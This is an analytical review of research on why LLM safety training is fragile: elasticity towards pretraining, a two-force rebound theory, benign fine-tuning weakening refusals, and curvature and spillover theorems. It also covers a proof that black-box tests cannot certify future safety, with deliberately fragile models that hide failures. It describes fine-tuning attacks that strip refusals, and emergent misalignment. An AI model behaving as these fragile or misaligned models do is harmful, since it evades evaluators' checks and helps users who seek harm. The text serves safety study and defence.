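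## The claim that models spring back towards pretraining

An attacker with a copy of a model's weights can reverse its safety training with further fine-tuning, so they don't need a jailbreak. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general reason why this is so easy. Ji and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model to a stretched spring: pretraining sets its resting position, fine-tuning pulls it away, and a little further training lets it return. They call this property elasticity. The paper won a best paper award at the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

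The experiments behind the claim that models spring back towards pretraining show that fine-tuned behaviour can reverse quickly. The theorem offered in support of the claim doesn't explain why, and a later theory accounts for some of the evidence better.

Formally, an aligned model is elastic if a simple procedure can return it to within a small distance of the base model, using far less data than the alignment used. Elasticity is a stronger condition than reversal, which requires only that the fine-tuned behaviour disappears.

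### Prediction as compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. If the model assigns the next token a probability of one in eight, a code based on its predictions needs $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits to record that token. The compressed size of a text is the sum of these bits over its tokens, and pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both minimise that sum. The compressed size of a dataset therefore measures how well a model fits it.

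Ji and colleagues simplify the analysis by treating every token as a 0 or a 1. A dataset then becomes a tree in which each text is a path from the root and each branch carries the share of texts that follow it. If 70 texts in 100 begin with 0, the branch labelled 0 carries 0.7. A model with a limited number of weights can't store the whole tree, so Ji and colleagues cut off everything below a depth $d$, which depends on the model's size. They split longer texts into segments of at most $d$ tokens, then apply a Huffman code, which gives shorter codes to more common segments.

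Write $\gamma$ for a dataset's average code length. (Ji and colleagues also divide by the length of the text, which doesn't affect the argument.) Some datasets are easier to compress than others, so they compare $\gamma$ with the cost of a code that treats all $M$ possible segments as equally likely:

$$\text{normalised compression rate} = \log M - \gamma.$$

### The elasticity theorem

The theorem concerns a model fitted to three datasets at once: the pretraining data, the alignment data and a small set of new data. The pretraining data is $k$ times as large as the alignment data, and the new data is $l$ times as large, with $k$ very large and $l$ very small. As the new data grows,

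$$\frac{d}{dl}(\text{rate for alignment data}) = \Theta\!\left(k \times \frac{d}{dl}(\text{rate for pretraining data})\right).$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. According to the theorem, both derivatives are also positive. Ji and colleagues interpret this to mean that new data worsens the model's fit to both older datasets, but the fit to the alignment data worsens about $k$ times as fast.

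They liken this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiffer one stretches less. Each spring's stiffness corresponds to the size of a dataset, and its stretch to the change in the model's KL divergence from that dataset. Unlike a stretched spring, which returns when someone lets go, a fine-tuned model stays as it is until someone trains it again.

### A problem with the signs

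The definition of the normalised rate doesn't match the description that follows it. With eight possible segments, a code that treats them as equally likely needs 3 bits per segment. A code that needs 2 bits has a normalised rate of 1, and a worse code that needs 2.5 bits has a rate of 0.5. A higher rate is therefore better, but the description says that a lower one is. Under the definition as written, the theorem's positive derivatives mean that new data makes the model fit both older datasets better.

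Reversing the convention doesn't solve the problem, because the two rates can't both rise or both fall. The theorem's model is an average of its datasets, weighted by size. Before the new data arrives, that average is the best possible fit to the pretraining and alignment data combined. At a best fit, a tiny change in any direction leaves the total code length the same, just as the ground is level at the bottom of a valley. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes in average code length for the pretraining and alignment data, then to a first approximation

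$$k\,\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 = 0.$$

This confirms the factor of $k$. The alignment data's average changes $k$ times as much because the same total change is spread over $k$ times less data. But the signs are opposite, so a worse fit to one dataset means a better fit to the other. Both signs are positive in the published proof because its calculation for the pretraining data leaves the alignment data out of a denominator. The missing term is large enough to reverse the sign.

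Which fit gets worse depends on what the new data resembles. If the new data consists of harmful answers like those in the pretraining data, the model fits the alignment data worse and the pretraining data very slightly better, which is close to what Ji and colleagues intended. However, their theorem assumes that the three datasets are statistically independent. Under that assumption, the fit to the alignment data improves, because unrelated new data spreads the model's probability more evenly over texts that pretraining had made unlikely.

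### An example with a ratio of 100,000

Suppose the pretraining data contains 100 million replies to requests for phishing emails, 10% of which are refusals. The alignment data adds 1,000 refusals, so $k$ is 100,000. An attacker then adds ten replies that comply, so $l$ is 0.01.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in the combined data | 10,001,000 | 10,001,000 |
| All replies in the combined data | 100,001,000 | 100,001,010 |
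| How often the fitted model refuses | 10.0009% | 10.0009% |

The ten new replies raise the alignment data's average code length by about $10^{-7}$ nats and lower the pretraining data's by about $10^{-12}$ nats. The first change is 100,000 times as large as the second, as the theorem requires. But neither has any practical effect, because the model refused only about 10% of requests before the attack. A model fitted to all three datasets at once would barely have learned from the safety training, leaving almost nothing to reverse.

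### Where the theorem's premises fail

The example assumes that the model fits all its data together, which is the premise furthest from practice. In real training, developers finish pretraining, then fine-tune on alignment data alone, and an attacker later trains on new data alone. Each stage can therefore have far more influence than its share of the data suggests. Olmo 3's chat version refuses most harmful requests, although fine-tuning data made up only a small share of its training data. Luo and colleagues' bilingual model soon stopped writing French, whereas a model fitted to all the data together would have continued to write it.

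For the same reason, the theorem can't explain how ten harmful examples can undo safety training. In a model fitted to the combined data, ten examples among trillions of tokens would have almost no effect. They matter because they come last and the attacker trains on them repeatedly.

The theorem also assumes that the probabilities in all three trees follow a Pareto distribution with the same parameters for every dataset, so that a few segments are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call this assumption the main limitation of their theory. They also assume that the distribution's minimum value, $c$, is large, but their definitions fix the distribution's average at 1, which forces $c$ below 1. The factor of $k$ still holds, because the argument from the best fit doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. But giving every dataset the same shape rules out any effect of how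 varied the alignment data is, which may be large.

### Is it easier to train backwards?

Ji and colleagues call a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution "resistance". To test for it, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on Alpaca (general instructions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and BeaverTails (safety). They saved a checkpoint after each third of training and collected each checkpoint's answers to prompts outside the training data. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later checkpoints' answers, which they call forward alignment, and later checkpoints on earlier checkpoints' answers, which they call inverse alignment.

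For Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, training the first checkpoint on the second's answers gave a loss of 0.2018, while the reverse gave 0.1589. Inverse alignment had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although the size of the gap varied widely:

| Data | Average inverse loss | Average forward loss | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.201 | 0.240 | 0.0033 | 0.0961 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.192 | 0.217 | 0.0002 | 0.0604 |
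| BeaverTails | 0.242 | 0.256 | 0.0007 | 0.0432 |

The average gap was smallest on the safety data, where resistance would matter most.

A difference in the answers themselves could also produce this pattern. The average loss on a set of texts is

$$\text{loss} = \text{entropy of the texts} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{texts} \,\|\, \text{model}).$$

Entropy measures how unpredictable the texts are, and training cannot reduce it. Forward and inverse alignment use different texts, so their losses can differ even if the two models are equally far from their targets. If the first checkpoint's answers were 0.043 nats per token more predictable than the second's, that difference alone would explain the Alpaca result. This could easily happen because Ji and colleagues used sampling settings that strongly favoured likely tokens. Under such settings, a model with little fine-tuning may repeat itself,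 which makes its text easy to predict.

The same difference in entropy could affect all 27 comparisons, so their agreement doesn't rule out this explanation. A simple control would be to train an unrelated model on both sets of answers. If the earlier checkpoint's answers were also easier for that model to learn, the gap would reflect the texts and not a pull towards pretraining.

Even if the asymmetry is real, it could have another explanation. The later checkpoint had passed through the earlier one's state during training, but not vice versa. A remaining trace of that earlier state could make it easier to return to, without any pull from the pretraining data.

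### How quickly fine-tuned behaviour reverses

The second set of experiments is closer to what an attacker would do. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews from IMDb, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They gave each model the first two to eight tokens of a review, let it write the rest, and used a classifier to measure how often the result was positive. They repeated the experiment with safe and then unsafe answers from the BeaverTails dataset, using another model to score the safety of the models' answers.

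A small amount of opposing data caused a rapid drop, which then levelled off. Models with more positive training started higher, fell faster and ended lower. Ji and colleagues attribute the rapid drop to the model rebounding towards pretraining, and the levelling off to the model's resistance to moving further.

The first part of this pattern can be explained without a spring, since learning curves often start steep and flatten out, and a model with a higher score can fall further. It is harder to explain why models with more positive training ended up less positive than the others. A spring that pulled every model back to the same point wouldn't produce that result either. Training on 10,000 positive reviews may have taught a model how to write reviews, so training on negative ones only had to change the sentiment.

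Ji and colleagues also ran the IMDb experiment with negative reviews first and found the same rapid reversal. In another version, they used DPO for the second stage, with negative reviews as the preferred answers, and the effect persisted. But the first stage was still supervised fine-tuning, so this doesn't show how easily a preference-trained model would revert.

Ji and colleagues found evidence that pretraining matters by varying the base model. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones dropped faster at first and then levelled off more. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also reverted on the IMDb task. They also compared public checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. Checkpoints with more pretraining dropped faster, and the same trend held among those saved at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 trillion tokens.

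This result fits the spring analogy best, because more pretraining data means a larger $k$. But a model with more parameters or more pretraining may learn faster from any new data, including negative reviews. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train each checkpoint on an unrelated task with the same number of examples. If the later checkpoints also learned that task faster, the TinyLlama result would be evidence that they learn faster in general.

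### A theory with two forces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain reversal through the training process itself. They define an alignment score $S$, the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, and calculate how one small step of supervised fine-tuning changes it.

The simplest case has answers of a single token, and training on one token doesn't directly affect the scores of others. Supervised fine-tuning then changes each token's score in proportion to $p_i - \pi_i$, where $p_i$ is the token's share of the training data and $\pi_i$ is the probability the model already gives it. Training therefore pushes the model towards the data and away from what it currently says. Let $q^+$ be the model's distribution over its aligned answers alone and $q^-$ its distribution over the rest. With a learning rate of $\eta$,

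$$\Delta S = \eta\, S(1-S)\Bigl[\underbrace{\textstyle\sum_i p_i(q_i^+ - q_i^-)}_{\text{driving force}} \; \underbrace{-\, S\textstyle\sum_i (q_i^+)^2 + (1-S)\sum_i (q_i^-)^2}_{\text{rebound force}}\Bigr].$$

The driving force is positive when the training data looks more like the model's aligned answers than its other answers. The rebound force depends on how often the model already gives aligned answers and how varied each kind of answer is. The sum of squared probabilities is lower when answers are more varied. It is 1 if the model always uses the same word and 0.1 if it chooses equally among ten.

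A model might refuse 90% of harmful requests and comply with the rest, using one of ten equally likely openings. If it always refuses with the same word, the rebound force is $-0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.89$. If it chooses equally among ten refusals, the force is only $-0.08$. Training on data that resembles neither kind of answer would therefore erode the repetitive refusals about eleven times as fast.

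The force grows as the model becomes more aligned, and Huang and colleagues conclude that strongly aligned states are easier to reverse. The factor $S(1-S)$ complicates this conclusion because it shrinks as $S$ approaches 1. The repetitive model's refusal rate falls by $0.080\eta$ per step when it is 90%, but by only $0.0098\eta$ when it is 99%. The log-odds of refusal do fall faster at 99%.

The formula doesn't refer to the base model. If aligned and other answers are equally varied, the rebound force is zero at a score of 50%, whatever the score was after pretraining. "Rebound" is a slightly misleading name, because the force doesn't pull a model towards where it started. It also always acts alongside the driving force. When a model is trained on a fair sample of its own answers, the two forces cancel and the score stays the same.

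The general theorem covers answers of any length and allows training on one text to affect others. It assumes that these effects stay roughly constant during fine-tuning, which may be reasonable for short runs on limited data. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the assumption holds at industrial scale, and they leave DPO and reinforcement learning for future work.

### Bad behaviour reverses too

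The rebound force changes sign when misaligned answers dominate, so the theory predicts that bad behaviour is also unstable. Huang and colleagues tested this with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad advice in a narrow area makes a model behave badly in many others. They briefly trained base models on general instructions, then on 8,192 examples of harmful or incorrect advice, and finally on correct advice. The misaligned behaviour disappeared within a few steps of the final stage. When they trained models on safe answers and then on unsafe ones, safety also fell quickly to its starting level, however long the models had trained on safe answers.

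The experiments don't show that the rebound force caused either reversal. In both cases, the second stage used data that opposed the first, so the driving force pushed in the same direction as the rebound force. The results also don't favour this theory over elasticity, since an elastic model should return from a misaligned state too. Ji and colleagues had already shown reversal in both directions by including a test that trained on negative reviews first. The result is still good news for developers, because it suggests that bad behaviour acquired through narrow fine-tuning can be as fragile as safety training.

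### Repetitive refusals are more fragile

The two theories differ more clearly on the variety of the training data. Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B to refuse the same set of harmful requests in four ways:

- with one fixed sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that"
- with ten similar sentences, chosen at random
- with safe answers that Qwen3-8B had written for each request
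- with those answers rewritten in ten styles, such as witty, poetic and technical

More varied training produced a higher safety rate in the first stage. In the second stage, models with repetitive training lost their safety faster, even when compared with models at the same safety rate. This happened whether the second stage trained them on unsafe answers or on Alpaca's general instructions, which have little to do with safety.

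Elasticity can't explain this result, because all four datasets covered the same requests and the theorem assumes that every dataset has the same distribution of probabilities. The result fits the rebound force well, but Huang and colleagues didn't measure the force itself, and their datasets differed in more than variety. An answer written for a particular request probably contains more information about why the request is harmful than a stock sentence does, so the model may learn a more general lesson from it. Alpaca isn't entirely neutral either, because it trains a model to follow instructions.

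If the explanation is right, ordinary safety training has a weakness. Llama 2's chat model, which began its refusals with two stock openings, was close to the repetitive end of this range. Developers could make refusals more durable by varying them, without changing the training objective.

### What earlier training leaves behind

A model can return to its original behaviour without returning to its original probabilities. Suppose a base model refuses 20% of requests, using a hundred equally common openings, including "Sorry". After safety training and reversal, it may again refuse 20% of requests but begin half of those refusals with "Sorry". Its alignment score would be the same, but a new round of training on "Sorry" would overlap with its existing refusals fifty times as much as with the base model's, making the driving force larger.

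Huang and colleagues call the resulting speed-up rehearsal priming. To test for it, they trained models to show a behaviour, reversed it, then repeated the original training. They began the third stage from checkpoints whose scores were within half a percentage point of the starting level. For emergent misalignment, where they had only 44 test prompts, the margin was three points. Models trained for longer in the first stage relearned the behaviour faster in the third. This held for safe answers, misaligned advice, positive reviews and negative reviews.

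They also measured how much probability the reversed Gemma models gave to the text from the first stage. These are the average log-probabilities per token, in nats, across three runs:

| First-stage text | No first stage | 128 steps | 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | −1.380 | −1.148 | −1.106 | −1.072 | −1.044 |
| Misaligned advice | −2.326 | −2.164 | −2.188 | −2.100 | −2.143 |
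| Positive reviews | −2.990 | −2.882 | −2.875 | −2.869 | −2.863 |
| Negative reviews | −3.037 | −2.919 | −2.914 | −2.909 | −2.902 |

After 1,024 steps of safety training, and after the model's behaviour had then fully reversed, a typical token of the safe answers was still about 40% more probable than in the starting model. At that rate, a safe answer of 100 tokens would be about 400 trillion times more probable. The model was no safer than the starting model by the behavioural measure, but it was much closer to being able to reproduce the safe answers.

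Part of this difference may be unrelated to safety. The reference model in the first column had been through neither stage, whereas the others had also trained on the second-stage data, which covered the same kinds of subject. Training on thousands of negative reviews probably makes a model better at predicting positive ones too. For positive reviews, about 85% of the increase had already appeared at 128 steps. A model trained only on the second-stage data would have been a better reference.

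The further increase with longer first stages is better evidence of a lasting trace. It was consistent for safe answers and both kinds of review, though the misalignment figures were noisier. The increase may still be confounded, because a model with a longer first stage may have needed a longer second stage to return to its starting score.

A developer can train a model that has become misaligned on good advice until it passes every behavioural test, but because of the faster relearning, a few steps of training on bad advice may bring the misalignment back. The same effect helps a developer restore safety training that someone has removed.

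These traces come from an earlier round of fine-tuning, so they don't directly show what survives from pretraining. Huang and colleagues' assumption about stable training effects doesn't cover pretraining either. Their results do show that fine-tuning, like pretraining, can be hard to override, since even 128 steps of it can leave traces that a later stage doesn't erase.

### How to tell the theories apart

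Elasticity and the two-force theory both predict quick reversal when new data opposes the old, so more experiments of that kind won't distinguish them. Elasticity also predicts faster reversal as the ratio of pretraining to alignment data grows. In the two-force theory, the amount of pretraining can matter only through its effect on the model's current answers and on how the model learns from new text. The TinyLlama results therefore favour elasticity, unless faster learning in general explains them. The results on repetitive refusals favour the two-force theory.

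The lasting effect of earlier training is harder to attribute to either theory. Huang and colleagues consider it compatible with elasticity, but a pull towards pretraining doesn't explain why two models with the same score should differ depending on how long each had trained before the reversal. Both theories could be partly right. The pretraining data may shape where a model tends to settle, while the variety of its answers may affect how fast it changes.

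A more direct test is to measure whether fine-tuning on harmless data brings a model closer to its base model. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran this test on the chat versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned each model on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions. They selected the examples at random, or took those with the largest gradients (the ones that called for the biggest adjustments to the weights), or took those with gradients near the median.

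| Model | Examples | KL divergence, base model | KL divergence, aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Near the median | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Near the median | 0.68 | 0.06 |

In both models, training on the examples with the largest gradients left the model closer to its base version and further from its aligned version. This agrees with elasticity, although Llama stayed much closer to the aligned model throughout. But a model can move closer to its base version without any pull from pretraining. Many of the examples with large gradients asked for very short answers, whereas chat models tend to write at length. Training on these examples may have undone that habit and so made the model's style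 more like that of its base version.

Bach and colleagues also checked whether the gradients pointed from the aligned weights back towards the base weights. They measured agreement on a scale from −1 to 1, using only the 1,000 weights in each group that alignment had changed most. In one part of Qwen's last layer, examples with the largest gradients scored 0.119 and those near the median scored 0.104. In one part of Llama's last layer, the scores were 0.104 and 0.102. Neither model showed a difference between the two sets of examples in its middle layers. The gradients therefore show at most a weak pull back towards pretraining in these models.

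## How harmless fine-tuning can undo safety training

A model can lose its safety training even when nobody is trying to remove it. Companies often fine-tune a chat model on their own material, such as code or customer questions, without intending to change what it refuses. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples could erase a model's refusals. Fine-tuning on common, harmless public datasets also weakened refusals, "though to a lesser extent".

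Harmless fine-tuning can still undo safety training in newer models. The extent of the damage depends on the data, the training method and how researchers measure safety. Several theorems offer an explanation, but most require conditions that nobody has checked in a large model.

### How often refusals weaken

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report the broadest measurements in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

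Most of these runs used LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. Among the seven models in the main comparison, general instructions from Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs, raising compliance by a median of 22 points. Dolly weakened refusals in 18 runs and coding instructions in 15. School maths and medical exam questions mostly had no effect, though maths raised one model's compliance by 23 to 35 points. Repeating a run with a different random seed could change compliance by as much as 26 points, so a single run is weak evidence.

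Training all the weights did more damage. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and measured how often they answered harmful requests:

| Model | Weights trained | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | All | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | All | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
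| Qwen 2.5 7B | LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent the loss of safety. A copy of Llama trained on about 10,000 more refusals started with a measured failure rate of zero, and fine-tuning it on 100 Alpaca examples raised that rate to 59.6%.

Guo and colleagues stress that safety suffered much more than general ability. This is a fair description of Qwen after 100 examples, but less so of Llama. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Results from training that damages a model this much are a poor guide to what a careful company would experience.

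Studies also report conflicting results for the same model and data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school maths substantially reduced the safety of Llama 3.1 8B. Cao and colleagues found that the same model complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests after training on maths or medical questions.

Automated judges may explain some of the disagreement. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions. The model then often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Results also depended on the test used, as Llama 3.1 8B looked safer after maths training when tested on one set of harmful requests and less safe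 when tested on another.

This error is unlikely to explain Cao and colleagues' results, because their judges had a separate label for incoherent text. Training length might explain part of the difference. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models generally became less safe during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they began. Cao and colleagues stopped after 1,600 examples, about an eighth of one pass through the Alpaca data used in the other study.

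### How curvature could bend training towards unsafe weights

Earlier experiments found that disabling a carefully chosen 3% or so of a model's weights destroys its refusals. Safety therefore seems to depend on a few sensitive directions, each a particular way of changing many weights at once. If a model has 8 billion weights and 100 sensitive directions, only about one part in 80 million of a random change's squared length lies along them, so training on maths should almost always leave the model nearly unchanged in those directions.

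Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training can start out missing the sensitive directions and then curve into them. They measure damage as the fall in the average log-probability of ideal safe answers. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ to the aligned weights $\theta^*$,

$$\text{damage} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^\top F\, \Delta\theta.$$

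$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the probabilities of safe answers respond to a change in each direction. Its eigenvalues give the sensitivity of its main directions. Let $P$ keep only the part of a change that lies along the $d$ most sensitive directions, and let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** Each of the $d$ directions has an eigenvalue of at least $s$, and all the other eigenvalues add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
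2. **Initial orthogonality.** The gradient almost misses the sensitive directions at the start: $\|Pg\| \le \varepsilon$.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The gradient turns towards them as training proceeds: $\|F^{1/2}P\,(\nabla g)\,g\| \ge \gamma$, where $\nabla g$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss.

The first theorem gives the cost of moving along the sensitive directions:

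$$\text{damage} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|F^{1/2}P\,\Delta\theta\|^2 - O(\|\Delta\theta\|^3).$$

The second gives a minimum for how far training moves along them by time $t$:

$$\|F^{1/2}P\,(\theta(t)-\theta^*)\| \ge \tfrac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \varepsilon t - O(t^3).$$

If the error terms are negligible, substituting the second into the first gives damage of at least $\gamma^2t^4/8$. Doubling the training time would then multiply this lower bound by 16.

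A model with two weights shows how this works. Let $x$ affect only the new task and $y$ affect safety, with damage equal to $50y^2$. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is $-x - xy$. At the starting point, $x = y = 0$, the loss falls fastest along $x$, and $y$ has no first-order effect on it. Once $x$ is positive, raising $y$ also lowers the loss, so training raises $y too. If training follows the gradient continuously, then $x = \sinh t$ and $y = \cosh t - 1$, which is about $t^2/2$ when $t$ is small.

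| Training time | $x$ (task) | $y$ (safety) | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.0013 |
| 0.2 | 0.201 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 | 0.411 | 0.081 | 0.33 |

The first gradient has no sensitive part, so a developer who checked only that gradient would see no threat to safety and would have nothing to remove. Removing the sensitive part of each gradient throughout fine-tuning would keep $y$ at zero.

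### How well the curvature theory fits

The fourth-power law holds in this example because the damage is exactly quadratic. The two theorems as stated do not establish it in general. The weights move a distance roughly proportional to $t$, so the first theorem's error term is of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. A general proof would have to show that this error cancels or stays small.

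The theory also assumes that the aligned model gives ideal safe answers with exactly the right probabilities, so any change in those probabilities counts as damage, even if the model only switches from "I can't help" to "I won't help".

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on two small models. They estimated $F$ from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated it, as the first part of the condition requires. However, if each answer supplies one gradient, the estimate can't have more than 100 non-zero eigenvalues, however many the true $F$ has. They didn't measure curvature coupling because they thought it would take too much computation. Measuring it may be feasible on small models, since software can calculate $(\nabla g)g$ without building the full matrix $\nabla g$.

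They also scored how far each completed fine-tuning run had moved the weights along the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, this score mostly separated harmless datasets from harmful ones. With LoRA it did not. A judge rated the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 (safe) to 5:

| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3 1.7B, all weights | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, all weights |
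|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of conversations | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

LoRA training on summaries or maths left the Llama model as safe as before, although Springer and colleagues conclude that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. They also conclude that degradation is unavoidable, but their theorem proves this only where curvature coupling exists.

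The timing of the damage is also a problem for the fourth-power explanation. In one set of Cao and colleagues' runs, compliance typically rose by 22 points over 200 training steps, and 9 of those points came in the first 25 steps. Under a fourth-power law, those 25 steps would do about 0.02% of the damage. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the law covers only an initial period of unknown length and compliance is not the same as log-probability. But the steep early rise looks more like the result of training that affects refusals directly from the start.

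### When a few new examples must change other answers

*Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, analyses how training a model on one input can directly change its output on others. For example, a simple model might have two weights, multiply each by the corresponding number in a two-number input, and add the results. To raise the output on (1, 0) by 1, gradient descent adds 1 to the first weight. This also raises the output on (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6, even though the model wasn't trained on that input, but doesn't change the output on (0, 1).

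Their theorem extends this to models that are not linear:

$$\text{spillover} \ge c\left(\frac{\omega\, r}{\sigma}\right)^2.$$

Spillover is half the average squared change in the model's outputs on some other set of inputs. Here $r$ is the size of the model's initial error on the new examples, and $\sigma$ is the most that its outputs on those examples respond to a unit change in the weights. The overlap, $\omega$, is the least that its outputs on the other inputs respond, on average, to a unit change in the weights in any direction that training on the new examples can move them. The constant $c$ doesn't depend on the model.

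The bound explains why keeping the weights close to their starting values may not prevent side effects. The weights must move some minimum distance to fit the new examples, and if the overlap is large, even moving that far changes other answers.

The theorem assumes gradient descent on squared error, but language models normally train on log-probabilities. It also requires few examples, smooth behaviour near the starting weights and little total movement away from them. Because $\omega$ depends on the least responsive direction, the guarantee weakens as the number of examples grows. Awasthi and colleagues tested the theorem on linear and simple non-linear models, not language models. Spillover is a measure of change, and that change could make a model safer or less safe.

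The spillover and curvature theorems apply to nearly opposite cases. If the other inputs are harmful requests, a large overlap means that training affects refusals immediately. Springer and colleagues' second condition rules out such an immediate effect.

### Why testing a model cannot certify its future safety

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no black-box test can guarantee in advance that a model's refusals will survive fine-tuning. A black-box test examines only a model's answers, not its weights.

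The static test uses a set of forbidden question-and-answer pairs, and a model passes if it gives none of the forbidden answers. A model is robust to a particular update if it still gives none after one gradient step on the update's data, whatever the step size. The theorem is that, under mild conditions, even unlimited questioning can't distinguish a robust model from a fragile one.

The proof relies on different weights being able to produce identical answers. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights in turn. With weights of 1 and 1, or 10 and 0.1, it returns its input unchanged. If both versions are trained for one step of size 0.01 on an example where the input is 1 and the right output is 2, the first version's weights become 1.01 and 1.01, so it multiplies inputs by 1.02. The second version's become 10.001 and 0.2, so it multiplies them by 2.00. The second version's output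 changes about fifty times as much, even though both versions gave the same answers before the update.

In a larger network, the weights are matrices, and the proof inserts an invertible matrix $A$ between two layers:

$$W_2W_1 = (W_2A^{-1})(AW_1).$$

This changes the gradients but none of the model's answers. Someone who knows the update data can choose $A$ so that one step makes the model produce a particular forbidden answer. Bakman and colleagues show that, for a layer of width $h$, a single update can reveal up to $h-1$ forbidden pairs.

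They then deliberately trained language models to be fragile, using a different method from the one in the proof. These were the shares of safe answers to AdvBench's harmful requests:

| Llama 3.2 3B | Before | After one step on Alpaca | After one step on Dolly | After one step on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 97.5% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Fragile version | 95.4% | 8.5% | 22.3% | 92.3% |

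Despite the theorem, developers can still run useful tests by inspecting the weights, or by fine-tuning a copy and questioning it afterwards. But the fragile model stayed mostly safe after a training step on maths problems, so a trial update with one kind of data may not reveal a failure that another kind would cause.

Bakman and colleagues' unmodified models barely changed after one step, and they do not claim that ordinary training produces such extreme fragility. They also conclude that larger models can hide more bad behaviour, but they tested this by varying the number of LoRA weights in a single 3-billion-parameter model, not by comparing models of different sizes.

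### Whether refusals fail at the last step

Guo and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests, but that its last layers no longer turn this recognition into a refusal. This explanation of the damage does not rely on Springer and colleagues' curving path. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the sensitivity of safe answers to the weights in one part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions.

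They also tested the common explanation that a few unusual examples cause the damage by pushing the weights directly against safety training. After fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, Llama 3.1 8B still answered 53% to 67% of harmful requests, depending on how they measured conflict. With random examples, it answered 76%. Conflict therefore makes the damage worse but isn't necessary for it.

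The evidence that the damage begins in the last layer is weaker than it looks. When Guo and colleagues copied the safe model's last-layer activity into the damaged model, they restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. But a model calculates its next token directly from that activity, so copying it would work almost wherever the damage began. Cao and colleagues found that models with weakened refusals began to differ from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the network.

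Ten safety examples were enough to reduce harmful answers to zero after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Starting the answer with a refusal such as "I'm sorry" also cut one model's rate of harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1%. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that what the model learned about safety remains intact. However, starting the answer with a refusal also makes base models mostly safe, so this effect can't show that anything from safety training survived.

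### Bounds on the trade-off between safety and ability

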